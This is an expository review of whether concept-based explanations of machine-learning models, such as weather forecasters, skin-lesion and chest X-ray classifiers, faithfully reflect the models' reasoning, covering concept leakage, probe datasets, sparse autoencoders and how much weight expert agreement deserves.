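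The study had only four participants, so the ratings are useful mainly as feedback on the design. It also did not measure whether the forecasters followed the model more often when it was right, so an interface that increased trust in every forecast, including the bad ones, could have received the same ratings.

### A system that names the cause of the rain

In April 2025, the same group, led by Soyeon Kim (a different Kim led the work on TCAV), published a system that gives its explanations in forecasters' terms. A forecaster selects an area of rain on the radar image, and the system finds three past cases that the model represents in a similar way. It lists the five most probable rain mechanisms for each case. For a long east–west band of heavy summer rain, for example, the mechanisms include a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific High, a large area of high pressure that often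 determines where such rain falls.

The researchers assembled 63 concepts, each with at least 20 labelled examples. Twenty-five came from the daily reports that Korean forecasters write after the event, 30 from a meteorological institute's reports on heavy rain, and eight from studies that had grouped rain events statistically. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on the forecasting model's internal activations.

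The probes achieved a macro F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro score averages this over all the concepts. Average accuracy was also 77%, so the probes were wrong in almost a quarter of the tests. The search for similar cases was less reliable. On average, about 1.4 of the three cases it retrieved had the right label.

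The researchers also tested whether the concepts influenced the forecast, using scores adapted from TCAV. The scores were higher for concepts that forecasters associate with heavy rain, such as typhoons and fronts, as an expert would expect. But Kim and colleagues compared the scores only with one another, so it is hard to tell how high a score must be to be meaningful. "Convectional", the label for rain from rising warm air, had little influence on the forecast despite its importance in meteorology. The researchers suggest that its examples came from too many stages of development for one direction to represent them well.

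The researchers then changed the activations directly. In a case of rain brought by easterly winds, moving the activations along the "easterlies rainfall" direction enlarged the area of heavier rain in the southern part of the system, and moving them the other way shrank it. In a case of scattered showers, the "isolated" direction made light rain spread or fade. These examples show that the directions can affect the forecast, which the probes' accuracy alone could not show. They are weaker evidence that the directions represent the concepts they are named after, because a direction that represented only "more rain here" might have produced similar pictures. The researchers do not report a comparison with unrelated directions.

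Kim and colleagues write that the explanations fit experts' perceptions and make the model's predictions more trustworthy. They consulted forecasters about the design, and the system was ready to deploy on the Korean weather service's internal network. But they report no controlled test of whether the system changed forecasters' trust or improved their decisions.

### A measurement error called "convection"

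One of the paper's examples shows how this system could mislead a forecaster. When falling snow starts to melt in warmer air, it reflects radar strongly, so the radar shows a band of apparently heavy rain where much less is falling. Forecasters learn to recognize this "bright band" as a measurement artefact.

Kim and colleagues had too little data to train a probe for bright bands, but they ran examples from forecasters' reports through the system. The existing probes tended to label these examples "convection", with near 100% certainty. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers had trained five versions of each probe on different parts of the data and measured how much their outputs varied. For the bright bands, the outputs hardly varied.

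A forecaster who saw only this output would have little reason to doubt it. Convection is a common cause of heavy rain and often produces strong radar echoes, so the explanation would fit both the image and her training. The low uncertainty would make it seem even more reliable. But five probes trained on similar data with the same list of concepts can all make the same mistake, so their agreement shows only that the answer depends little on which examples each was trained on.

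The researchers present the case as an example of how the probes could help engineers debug the model. They suggest that when the probes consistently indicate convection with almost no uncertainty, the model may be overestimating rain because of a bright band. This pattern seems insufficient by itself, because real convection could produce the same output. An engineer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the height at which snow was melting or rain gauge measurements. In this case, forecasters had already identified the bright bands in their reports.

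The label might have accurately described the forecasting model's internal state. If the model also represented the bright band as convection, the error would lie in how it interpreted the radar data. Or the model might have represented the bright band and convection differently, and the probes, with no concept for a bright band, might have assigned the closest one available. The paper doesn't establish which happened. Either way, the forecaster would see a familiar explanation, given with near certainty, for heavy rain that was not falling.

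The probes performed relatively poorly on drizzle and other light rain, and their uncertainty was high. Kim and colleagues think the forecasting model is biased towards heavy rain and represents light rain poorly. The high uncertainty would at least give a forecaster reason to be careful with light rain, but she would have had no such warning for the bright bands, where she would have needed it most.

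### Editing a cyclone inside GraphCast

The Korean researchers chose their concepts in advance. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concepts that a weather model may have learned by itself. Much of this work examines GraphCast, a global model from Google DeepMind that learned from about 40 years of past weather. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the process to produce longer forecasts.

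Besides the feature that tracks tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow heavy tropical rain and the yearly spread of sea ice. The sea-ice features are surprising because GraphCast receives no data on ice, so it may have inferred the ice from other variables. But MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the match is only a correlation. They also found features that follow the grid GraphCast uses for its calculations and often have nothing to do with the weather. A forecaster shown only the recognizable features would therefore get too simple a picture of the model.

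The cyclone feature is also less definite than its name suggests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured how well the area where a feature was active overlapped with the area of the storm, using the formula

F1 = 2 × shared points / (points where the feature is active + points covered by the storm).

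If a feature is active at 60 points on the grid, a cyclone covers 40, and they share 25, the score is 2 × 25 / (60 + 40) = 0.5. The best feature in the main SAE had a median score of 0.51. It matched Hurricane Dorian closely when the storm was at its strongest, scoring 0.85, but was weak and patchy while Dorian was forming.

Liu and colleagues then trained four more SAEs on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. The best feature's median score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five SAEs. In some, one feature clearly matched cyclones best, while in another the runner-up was almost as good. Information about a storm's position, strength and pressure was always spread over several features, but the features and their ranking changed. So when a forecaster is told that GraphCast has "a cyclone feature", that feature may partly depend on which SAE was trained. Liu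 and colleagues also state that such matches "establish correspondence rather than use".

MacMillan and Ouellette also edited their cyclone feature in forecasts of Hurricane Ida, starting from 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly strengthening. At every six-hour step for ten days, they multiplied the feature's activation by a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5 and left everything else in that layer unchanged. Larger numbers produced stronger predicted storms. With all but the largest increase, Ida still followed roughly its usual path and weakened over land. At 1.5, the storm grew uncontrollably and became physically unrealistic. Other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

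They also checked whether the edited storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*.

The left side is the effect of the pressure gradient, where *g* is gravity and *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure. On the right, *v* is the wind speed around the eye, *r* is the distance from the eye, and *f* represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. For an invented storm with winds of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, and *f* = 0.00007 per second, the right side is 0.050 + 0.0035 = 0.0535. If an edit raises the wind to 60 metres per second, the right side becomes 0.072 + 0.0042 = 0.0762, so the pressure gradient must rise by about 42% to keep the balance. Increasing the wind without changing the pressure would produce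 an impossible storm.

For moderate edits, GraphCast's wind and pressure stayed close to this balance. MacMillan and Ouellette take this as a sign that the feature represents more than a superficial cue, such as strongly rotating air. But they note that later layers may have compensated for the edit. A crude push towards stronger rotation in one layer could produce a realistic storm if later layers adjusted the pressure to match. The physical checks would then be better evidence about GraphCast as a whole than about the feature.

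In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) edited a feature in a smaller weather model called SONNY. The feature was most active over western Europe during the record heatwave of June 2019. Adding more of it to the model's activations made the 24-hour forecast warmer by up to 1.4°C on average across Europe and by more than 3°C in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula, with little change elsewhere. The type of SAE mattered here too. Cheon had designed a new, nonlinear one, and a standard SAE's closest match for the heatwave was centred over the Middle East. The paper reports edits only to the heatwave feature, although its abstract can be read as saying that such experiments also confirmed a typhoon feature.

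The edits show that changing these features can change the forecasts, which a feature's close match with cyclones or heatwaves could not show by itself. The edits provide less evidence about how much an unedited forecast depends on a feature. Removing the feature and measuring how much worse the forecasts become would help answer that.

*WP-MIP* (2026), a project to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones, describes this line of research as promising and notes that rules requiring explanations for operational systems are beginning to appear. But none of these three SAE papers tested how forecasters respond to the features. The edits also don't show whether a particular forecast will be right. They changed Ida's strength much more than its path, so they reveal little about how GraphCast predicts where a hurricane will go.

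### Trust through a track record

Hurricane forecasters already use AI models, although such questions remain unanswered. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the 2025 hurricane season a "coming-of-age story" for these models, which had existed in some form since about 2022. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks a newer one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

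The experts interviewed in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) praised the model for its results. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that before the 2025 season ended, it had become one of the leading models for both storm track and intensity. New models usually take years of refinement after they are introduced. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the Hurricane Center, called it the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen.

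Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, formed in October and provided a further test. Conventional models initially predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 storm. A forecaster who trusted the AI model only when it agreed with the conventional ones would have ignored it when it was most useful. One storm proves little, but it added to evidence that already favoured the model.

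All of this evidence concerns weather, where forecasters make frequent predictions and soon see the results. It may not apply to forecasters of energy demand or financial markets, who work with different data and theories.

Even in weather, a track record is most informative about common situations. MacMillan and Ouellette note a concern that AI weather models may fail to predict extremes unlike anything in their training data. A forecaster facing such a storm would have few past cases to consult, and her own conceptual model might be no more reliable.

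## How can a concept explanation look right when the model's reasoning is not?

The bright band got the label "convection" because the list of labels had no entry for bright bands. An explanation can also satisfy an expert and still misdescribe the model because of faults in the model's concept scores, in the pictures that define a concept, or in how researchers judge explanations. Each fault has its own remedies, but so far all are partial.

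### Scores that carry more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from concept scores, so a dermatologist who sees the concepts may think she sees everything the output depends on. But she usually sees a word, while the output layer receives a number. Suppose a model scores "grey patterns" at 0.62 for one lesion and 0.68 for another, and the screen displays both as "present". If the output layer computes

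logit = 100(*c* − 0.65),

the logits are −3 and 3, and the probabilities of melanoma are 0.05 and 0.95. The two lesions have the same explanation and opposite diagnoses. In joint training, the network can learn to put the score just above or just below 0.65 according to anything in the photograph that predicts melanoma, including a ruler, and still be right about whether the lesion has grey patterns.

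Researchers call this concept leakage, meaning that the scores contain information about the answer that the true concept values do not. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it by training models on knee X-rays with a bottleneck of one concept and comparing them with a predictor that received the true grade for that concept. A model that used only the concept should have done no better than this predictor. The jointly trained models did much better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 across concepts, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor. The best of them was almost as accurate as a joint model with all ten concepts (0.42), so its single score must have contained most of the information the model needed.

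Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the two parts independently, which kept the errors close to those of the true concepts. Training them one after the other is not enough. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always "no". A network given only those answers could do no better than 50%, but the second network reached 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so different digits received different scores, and the second network learned to use the differences.

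Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.68. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) regard independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition, and they measured close to zero leakage in them. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 combinations, so a long list may still reveal a lot even though rounding limits each score.

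Ordinary testing tends to miss leakage because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it does not directly affect performance. Parisini and colleagues measure it by comparing how much the model's score and the true concept each reveal about the label:

leakage = max(0, *I*(score, label)/*H*(label) − *I*(true concept, label)/*H*(label)).

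Here *H* is the uncertainty about the label, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the score or the concept is known. If the true value of "grey patterns" removes 20% of the uncertainty about a diagnosis and the model's score removes 55%, the leakage is 0.35.

In one comparison, two models learned to classify pictures of coloured shapes with perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the labels. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model remained perfect and the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage measure distinguished the two. Across eight datasets, its correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was lowest for skin lesions, where the researchers used annotations from the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. If correcting a model's concepts makes it less accurate,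 the model certainly has leakage, but it may have leakage even if its accuracy improves.

The measure needs true concept values, which many recent models lack. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that also works on models with automatically generated concepts. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. Since the labels no longer match the images, a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. A widely used design that needs no human annotations did far better than chance, because its output layer could predict the class from the exact values of the scores.

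### Concepts that stand in for something else

A score can also measure the wrong feature. Suppose that in a clinic's collection, 90 of 100 lesions with grey patterns were photographed beside a ruler, compared with 10 of 100 lesions without them. A detector that responds only to rulers will still be right about grey patterns 90% of the time. Testing it on new photographs from the same clinic will not reveal the mistake, and a dermatologist who checks the explanation will usually find grey in the lesion. Editing the model's activations may not reveal it either. If the model uses rulers to predict melanoma, strengthening the direction labelled "grey patterns" will raise the melanoma score, and the analyst will wrongly attribute the increase to grey patterns.

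Something similar may have happened with a model trained on bird photographs. When Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for its "leg color" detector, the maps did not highlight the legs. All training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so the model could recognize the species from the whole bird and infer the leg color. The researchers acknowledge that saliency maps may be poorly suited to this question, so the maps give reason to suspect this shortcut but do not prove it.

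Another warning sign is a concept that is harder to detect than the thing it explains. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined an explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. This explanation suggests that the model first detects these objects and then uses them to identify the bathroom. On a 0–100 scale of detection accuracy, "bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "shower" 18.8, and the other three scored lower still. Across a large collection of concepts, the median score was 7.6, compared with 37.5 for the scenes they were supposed to explain. The model may well recognize bathrooms in some other way, with toilets merely appearing in the same pictures.

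Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and the ruler detector would pass because rulers are easy to see. A better test uses pictures of grey lesions without rulers and of lesions with rulers but no grey. The ruler detector would be wrong on every one. But somebody has to suspect the ruler first, and then find or make enough of these pictures.

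A model may have a detector that does respond to grey but not use it in the diagnosis, as was possible in the second melanoma study. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and checking whether the diagnosis changes, although another path through the model may compensate and hide the detector's effect.

### The same model with different example pictures

An analyst needs a probe dataset, a collection of pictures labelled with concepts, to connect a model with human concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two common probe datasets, one of about 20,000 pictures and one of about 10,000. For all three methods they used, changing the dataset changed the explanations considerably.

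The simplest method fits a weighted sum of concepts to the model's outputs. For the same model, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first dataset, but plaything and road with the second. An expert would probably trust the model after seeing the first list and distrust it after seeing the second.

The second method names individual units in the network. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. One was named a pool table detector from the first dataset and a horse detector from the second. Some units may respond to several things, but the name from one dataset usually fitted poorly when tested on the other.

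For concept activation vectors, the paper compares the directions that the two datasets produced for 32 concepts. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was below 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087), even though the probes detected their concepts well within each dataset. Two different directions can both separate pictures with dogs from pictures without them if the surroundings differ. Dogs appeared in 12% of the pictures in one dataset and 0.5% in the other, so the two probes learned from very different examples.

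Averaging over many random comparison sets, the usual way to stabilize concept vectors, would not solve this problem, because the concept examples stay the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but admit that few datasets have the necessary labels. They also tested each method on only one model. In a hospital, an analyst could at least build the explanation twice, with examples from two clinics, and distrust any concept whose importance changed. Agreement would be less informative, because both sets of examples could share a bias, such as rulers in photographs of suspicious lesions.

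### Reasons that are not on the list

A method that chooses from a list of expert concepts will return one of them regardless of what the model responded to, so it can conceal either a shortcut or a discovery. If a network had found a sign of melanoma that dermatologists do not know, a list of their own features would not include it.

In a bottleneck model, a missing concept can also distort the others. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. It may instead store what it can infer about the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade. Such leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed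 concepts from their datasets.

Parisini and colleagues suggest checking the list of concepts before building the model, by training a flexible classifier on the true concept values. They conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based model if the concepts predict the label poorly and no others are available. For the skin lesions, all 18 concepts together predicted whether a lesion was malignant with 99.9% accuracy, and 10 of them with 84.0%. The 99.9% figure may be so high because the dermatologists knew each diagnosis when they chose features to justify it. Passing the check shows that the listed concepts are sufficient for a diagnosis, but the model may still use something that isn't on the list, such as a ruler in the image.

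Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that refusing to work with incomplete concept lists would rule out many real tasks. The alternative is to let extra information through in a controlled way. On a bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts, a strict bottleneck model classified 48% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73%. The second model's training penalized errors made when all the named concepts had their true values, so it learned to respond properly to corrections.

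The named concepts seem to have kept their roles in this model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in this model and in the strict model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap with the strict model was only 2.0.

Still, a list of 22 concepts does not show an expert what the other 500 values contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. The second point seems wrong for a strict model with rounded scores. Its output depends only on the listed values, so they explain it completely, although its accuracy is poor. The first point is reasonable as long as the expert knows that the explanation is partial. The output layer in this example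 adds up weighted inputs, so a screen could show how much of the total came from the unnamed ones.

Adding more concept names makes an explanation harder for people to check. In a 2023 experiment with 125 crowd workers, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognized 72% of the concepts present in a picture when they had to check 8 concepts, and 57% when they had to check 32. Specialists would presumably do better with their own terms, but they also have less time.

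### Familiar features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders find features without a predefined list of concepts, and some of these features are easy to recognize. That does not necessarily mean the network learned those concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying sparse autoencoders to language models that had learned nothing.

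They took trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and made several randomized versions of each. In one, they replaced every parameter with a random number, matching the average and spread of the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. A third version was the model as saved before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each word every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between a word and its input.

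For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the right words were marked in new passages. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while in the smallest models the trained versions had a clearer advantage. The control with inconsistent words scored near chance, so the procedure does not give every description a high score.

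One possible reason is that the text already contains the structure. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that responds to "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the randomized models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. This measure therefore shows a difference that the descriptions don't, although the researchers consider it only a preliminary indicator of abstractness.

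Heap and colleagues' result undermines the inference from "this feature has a clear name" to "the model learned this concept". Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomizing parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, and they propose these partly randomized autoencoders as a routine comparison for new designs. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite work on chess in which trained networks gave much better features than random ones.

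*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a statistical test. The analyst measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, then repeats the whole procedure on *B* randomized networks. If *k* of them fit at least as well, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

With 99 randomized networks, of which 4 do as well as the trained one, *p* is 0.05.

A concept's score has to be compared with a suitable baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, whose concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values among locations destroys this smoothness, so every smooth concept easily outscores its shuffled version. The paper instead uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, and requires a concept to score higher than 95% of the scores from those networks. Weather also has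 smooth patterns, so a feature that follows cyclones would be better evidence of learning if untrained copies of the same weather model had no feature that followed them equally well.

Passing such a test shows only that training contributed to the feature. A well-trained ruler detector with the name "grey patterns" would pass.

### Choosing methods that experts like

The last problem arises when researchers choose which explanation methods to develop and publish. They often base the choice on whether the explanations agree with experts. Suppose a classifier relies on the lungs in 70 chest X-rays and on a text marker at the edge of the image in another 30. One method reports the true reason every time, while another always names a finding in the lungs. A radiologist who scores the explanations for clinical relevance will approve of 70 from the first method and perhaps all 100 from the second.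 If the researchers go by the higher score, they will then favor the second method, even though it hides the classifier's reliance on the text marker.

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes a bottleneck model that sorts chest X-rays into five diseases and healthy lungs. A radiologist spent about 20 minutes choosing the vocabulary, which the researchers used to extract 17 concepts from written reports. The model explains each diagnosis by showing the two highest-scoring concepts, such as "mass" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung).

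A radiologist with more than ten years of experience then scored explanations from six methods on 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 without. Scores ranged from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Three types of saliency map mostly received 0, often because they highlighted clear parts of the lung or areas outside it. The new system's explanations received 3 for every X-ray without cancer and for most of those with cancer. The paper does not make clear whether this was the same radiologist who chose the concepts.

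The new system had an advantage in this comparison unrelated to faithfulness. It could name only concepts from a radiologist's list, so even a wrong explanation would not look bizarre, whereas a saliency map can highlight any part of the image. The maps also explained a different, less accurate classifier, which may really have used areas outside the lungs. The maps may well have been poor, since the three methods agreed little with one another about the same classifier, but we cannot tell from the radiologist's scores whether a map misrepresented the classifier or accurately showed its poor reasoning.

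Besides matching expert opinion, Rafferty and colleagues' system classified the X-rays better than the ordinary network, with an F1 score of 0.87 against 0.74. They also trained its two parts independently, which limits leakage. But they don't report testing whether changing a concept changed the diagnosis. That test matters because the two highest-scoring concepts are not necessarily the ones that decided the case. The second part of the model is a decision tree, which might reach "lung cancer" through a lower-scoring concept or the absence of a concept. Showing the tree's actual path would be more faithful, but it might look less like a radiologist's reasoning.

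Expert ratings can still show whether doctors understand an explanation. To avoid favoring methods only because their explanations sound plausible, researchers can also include models with a known defect and reward methods for reporting it, as Kim and colleagues did when they wrote captions into photographs. A method would then lose points if it named a sensible lung finding for a model that actually relies on text markers. This works only for defects that researchers think to plant, and a method that detects a printed caption may miss a subtle difference between two hospitals' scanners.

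## When is agreement with expert knowledge evidence that a model can be relied on?

A radiologist who rates explanations by their clinical relevance may reward a method that hides the model's shortcuts. A match between an explanation and her own knowledge is still evidence about the model, but its strength depends on how often she would see the same match if the model relied on something invalid.

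### How much a match should count

Let *R* be the claim that the model used a valid reason, and let *M* be a match between its explanation and what the expert would expect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *R* after a match is

*P*(*R* | *M*) = *P*(*M* | *R*)*P*(*R*) / [*P*(*M* | *R*)*P*(*R*) + *P*(*M* | not *R*)*P*(not *R*)].

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the expert has no idea whether the reason is valid, so *P*(*R*) = 0.5, and valid reasons produce a matching explanation 90% of the time. If invalid reasons do so 30% of the time, a match raises the probability of *R* to

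0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

Now suppose the explanation method produces something plausible 85% of the time even when the model's reason is invalid, perhaps because it can only choose from a list of expert terms. A match then raises the probability that the reason is valid from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425) = 0.51. The expert has learned almost nothing, although the explanation she sees may be identical to the one in the previous case.

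| Valid reasons that match | Invalid reasons that match | *P*(*R*) after a match | *P*(*R*) after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.625 | 0.42 |

When valid reasons nearly always match, a mismatch should change her mind more than a match does. But with the method that nearly always produces something plausible, she would see a mismatch in only one case out of eight. In the last row, which describes a field where many of the valid cues are not yet known, a mismatch is much weaker evidence against the model.

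The expert cannot tell from the explanation what share of invalid reasons match expert knowledge, and that share is crucial. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, doctors trusted models more when their maps were plausible, even if a score beside the map marked it as unfaithful. This is roughly like using the first row of the table when the second applies.

Repeated matches can mislead her too. In the first row, three independent matches would raise the probability of *R* to 0.96. But matches from one model and one explanation method are rarely independent, because a method that hides the ruler in one photograph will probably hide it in the next.

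Treating an explanation as evidence also means asking what decision it should inform. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a paper by Guo, Ustun and a co-author that proposes using statistical decision theory to evaluate explanations for a stated purpose, such as debugging or clinical decision support. An explanation could be good enough to justify looking for a bug but too weak to settle a diagnosis.

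### From one explanation to a reliable model

A dermatologist who reads "melanoma: grey patterns" and decides to rely on the classifier infers that the classifier used the grey patterns, that this lesion is therefore a melanoma, and that the classifier will be right about future patients. The calculation above concerns only whether the model's reason was valid.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh's paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023, revised 2025), traces two of these inferences to ordinary conversation. When a colleague explains a decision, people assume that the explanation gives her actual reasons and that good reasons go with good decisions. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a model and its explanation.

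A valid reason can still lead to a wrong answer, since some moles have grey patterns. To help with an individual case, explanations have to be more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues imagine a model that is 90% accurate and two explanation methods, the more plausible of which leads doctors to accept the model's output in an extra 5% of cases. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of those extra acceptances are errors, or 0.5% of all cases. The other 4.5% are correct, so whether the more plausible method leads to more errors overall depends on what the doctors would have decided otherwise.

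They also prove a limit on what such explanations can achieve. Let *h* be the doctor's accuracy alone and *m* the model's. Let *a* be the share of correct outputs she accepts and *b* the share of wrong outputs she accepts. If her errors are independent of the model's, the accuracy of the two together is

*t* = *h* + *m*(1 − *h*)*a* − *h*(1 − *m*)*b*.

Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she accepts 90% of the model's outputs whether they are right or wrong, the pair's accuracy is *t* = 0.80 + 0.162 − 0.072 = 0.89, which is worse than the model alone. If she accepts 90% of the correct outputs but only half of the wrong ones, *t* rises to 0.92. When plausibility is independent of correctness, she accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate (*a* = *b*), and the pair cannot be more accurate than its better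 member.

Whether a model can be relied on for future patients is a separate question. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) cites a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy that had outperformed expert eye doctors during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Experts could not have predicted this problem from a sensible explanation of the model's output on a well-lit image.

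An implausible explanation might be a warning sign even when the model's answers are right. Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. Such a network could become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

### The asthma patients

The best argument for checking a model against expert knowledge comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

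Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) The researchers also trained a rule-based system, which was less accurate but readable. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

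Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used a model based on this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had been saving them.

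The researchers concluded that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

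Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a risk score for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected, but had not yet confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A conference abstract on this work, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rules about those conditions.

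Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients would have received the same care, so the asthma rule would have made the predictions more accurate. It took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma to see that the data were unsuitable for deciding whom to admit.

But the rule came from a readable model, so the researchers did not have to guess whether the explanation was faithful. The warning also came from a mismatch with expert knowledge. If every rule had looked sensible, that would have been much weaker evidence that the neural networks were safe than the mismatch was that they were unsafe, as the missing rules about chest pain and heart disease show.

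### When the experts are wrong

A mismatch can also mean that the experts are mistaken. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Suppose a model trained on those surgeons' judgements had recommended radical mastectomy on the grounds that it removed more tissue. The surgeons would have found this explanation convincing because the model had learned their error, and they would have thought a model that gave no weight to the amount of tissue removed was wrong.

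The pneumonia data contain milder examples. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. Caruana and colleagues' new model had an AUC about 0.01 lower when it used these ranges than when it learned the shape of each curve from the data. The learned curve for age showed small jumps in the risk of death at 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the jump at 67, through changes in activity or health insurance. The jump at 86 might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or it might be an artefact of the model. A doctor who expected risk to rise smoothly would find both jumps implausible, but she could not tell from the graph whether they were real.

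Experts also disagree with one another. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) notes that clinicians may not agree on a ground truth, and that they may mistake a plausible association for a cause. The clinicians in the first melanoma study often chose different features for the same lesion, so whether an explanation "matches expert knowledge" can depend on which expert reads it.

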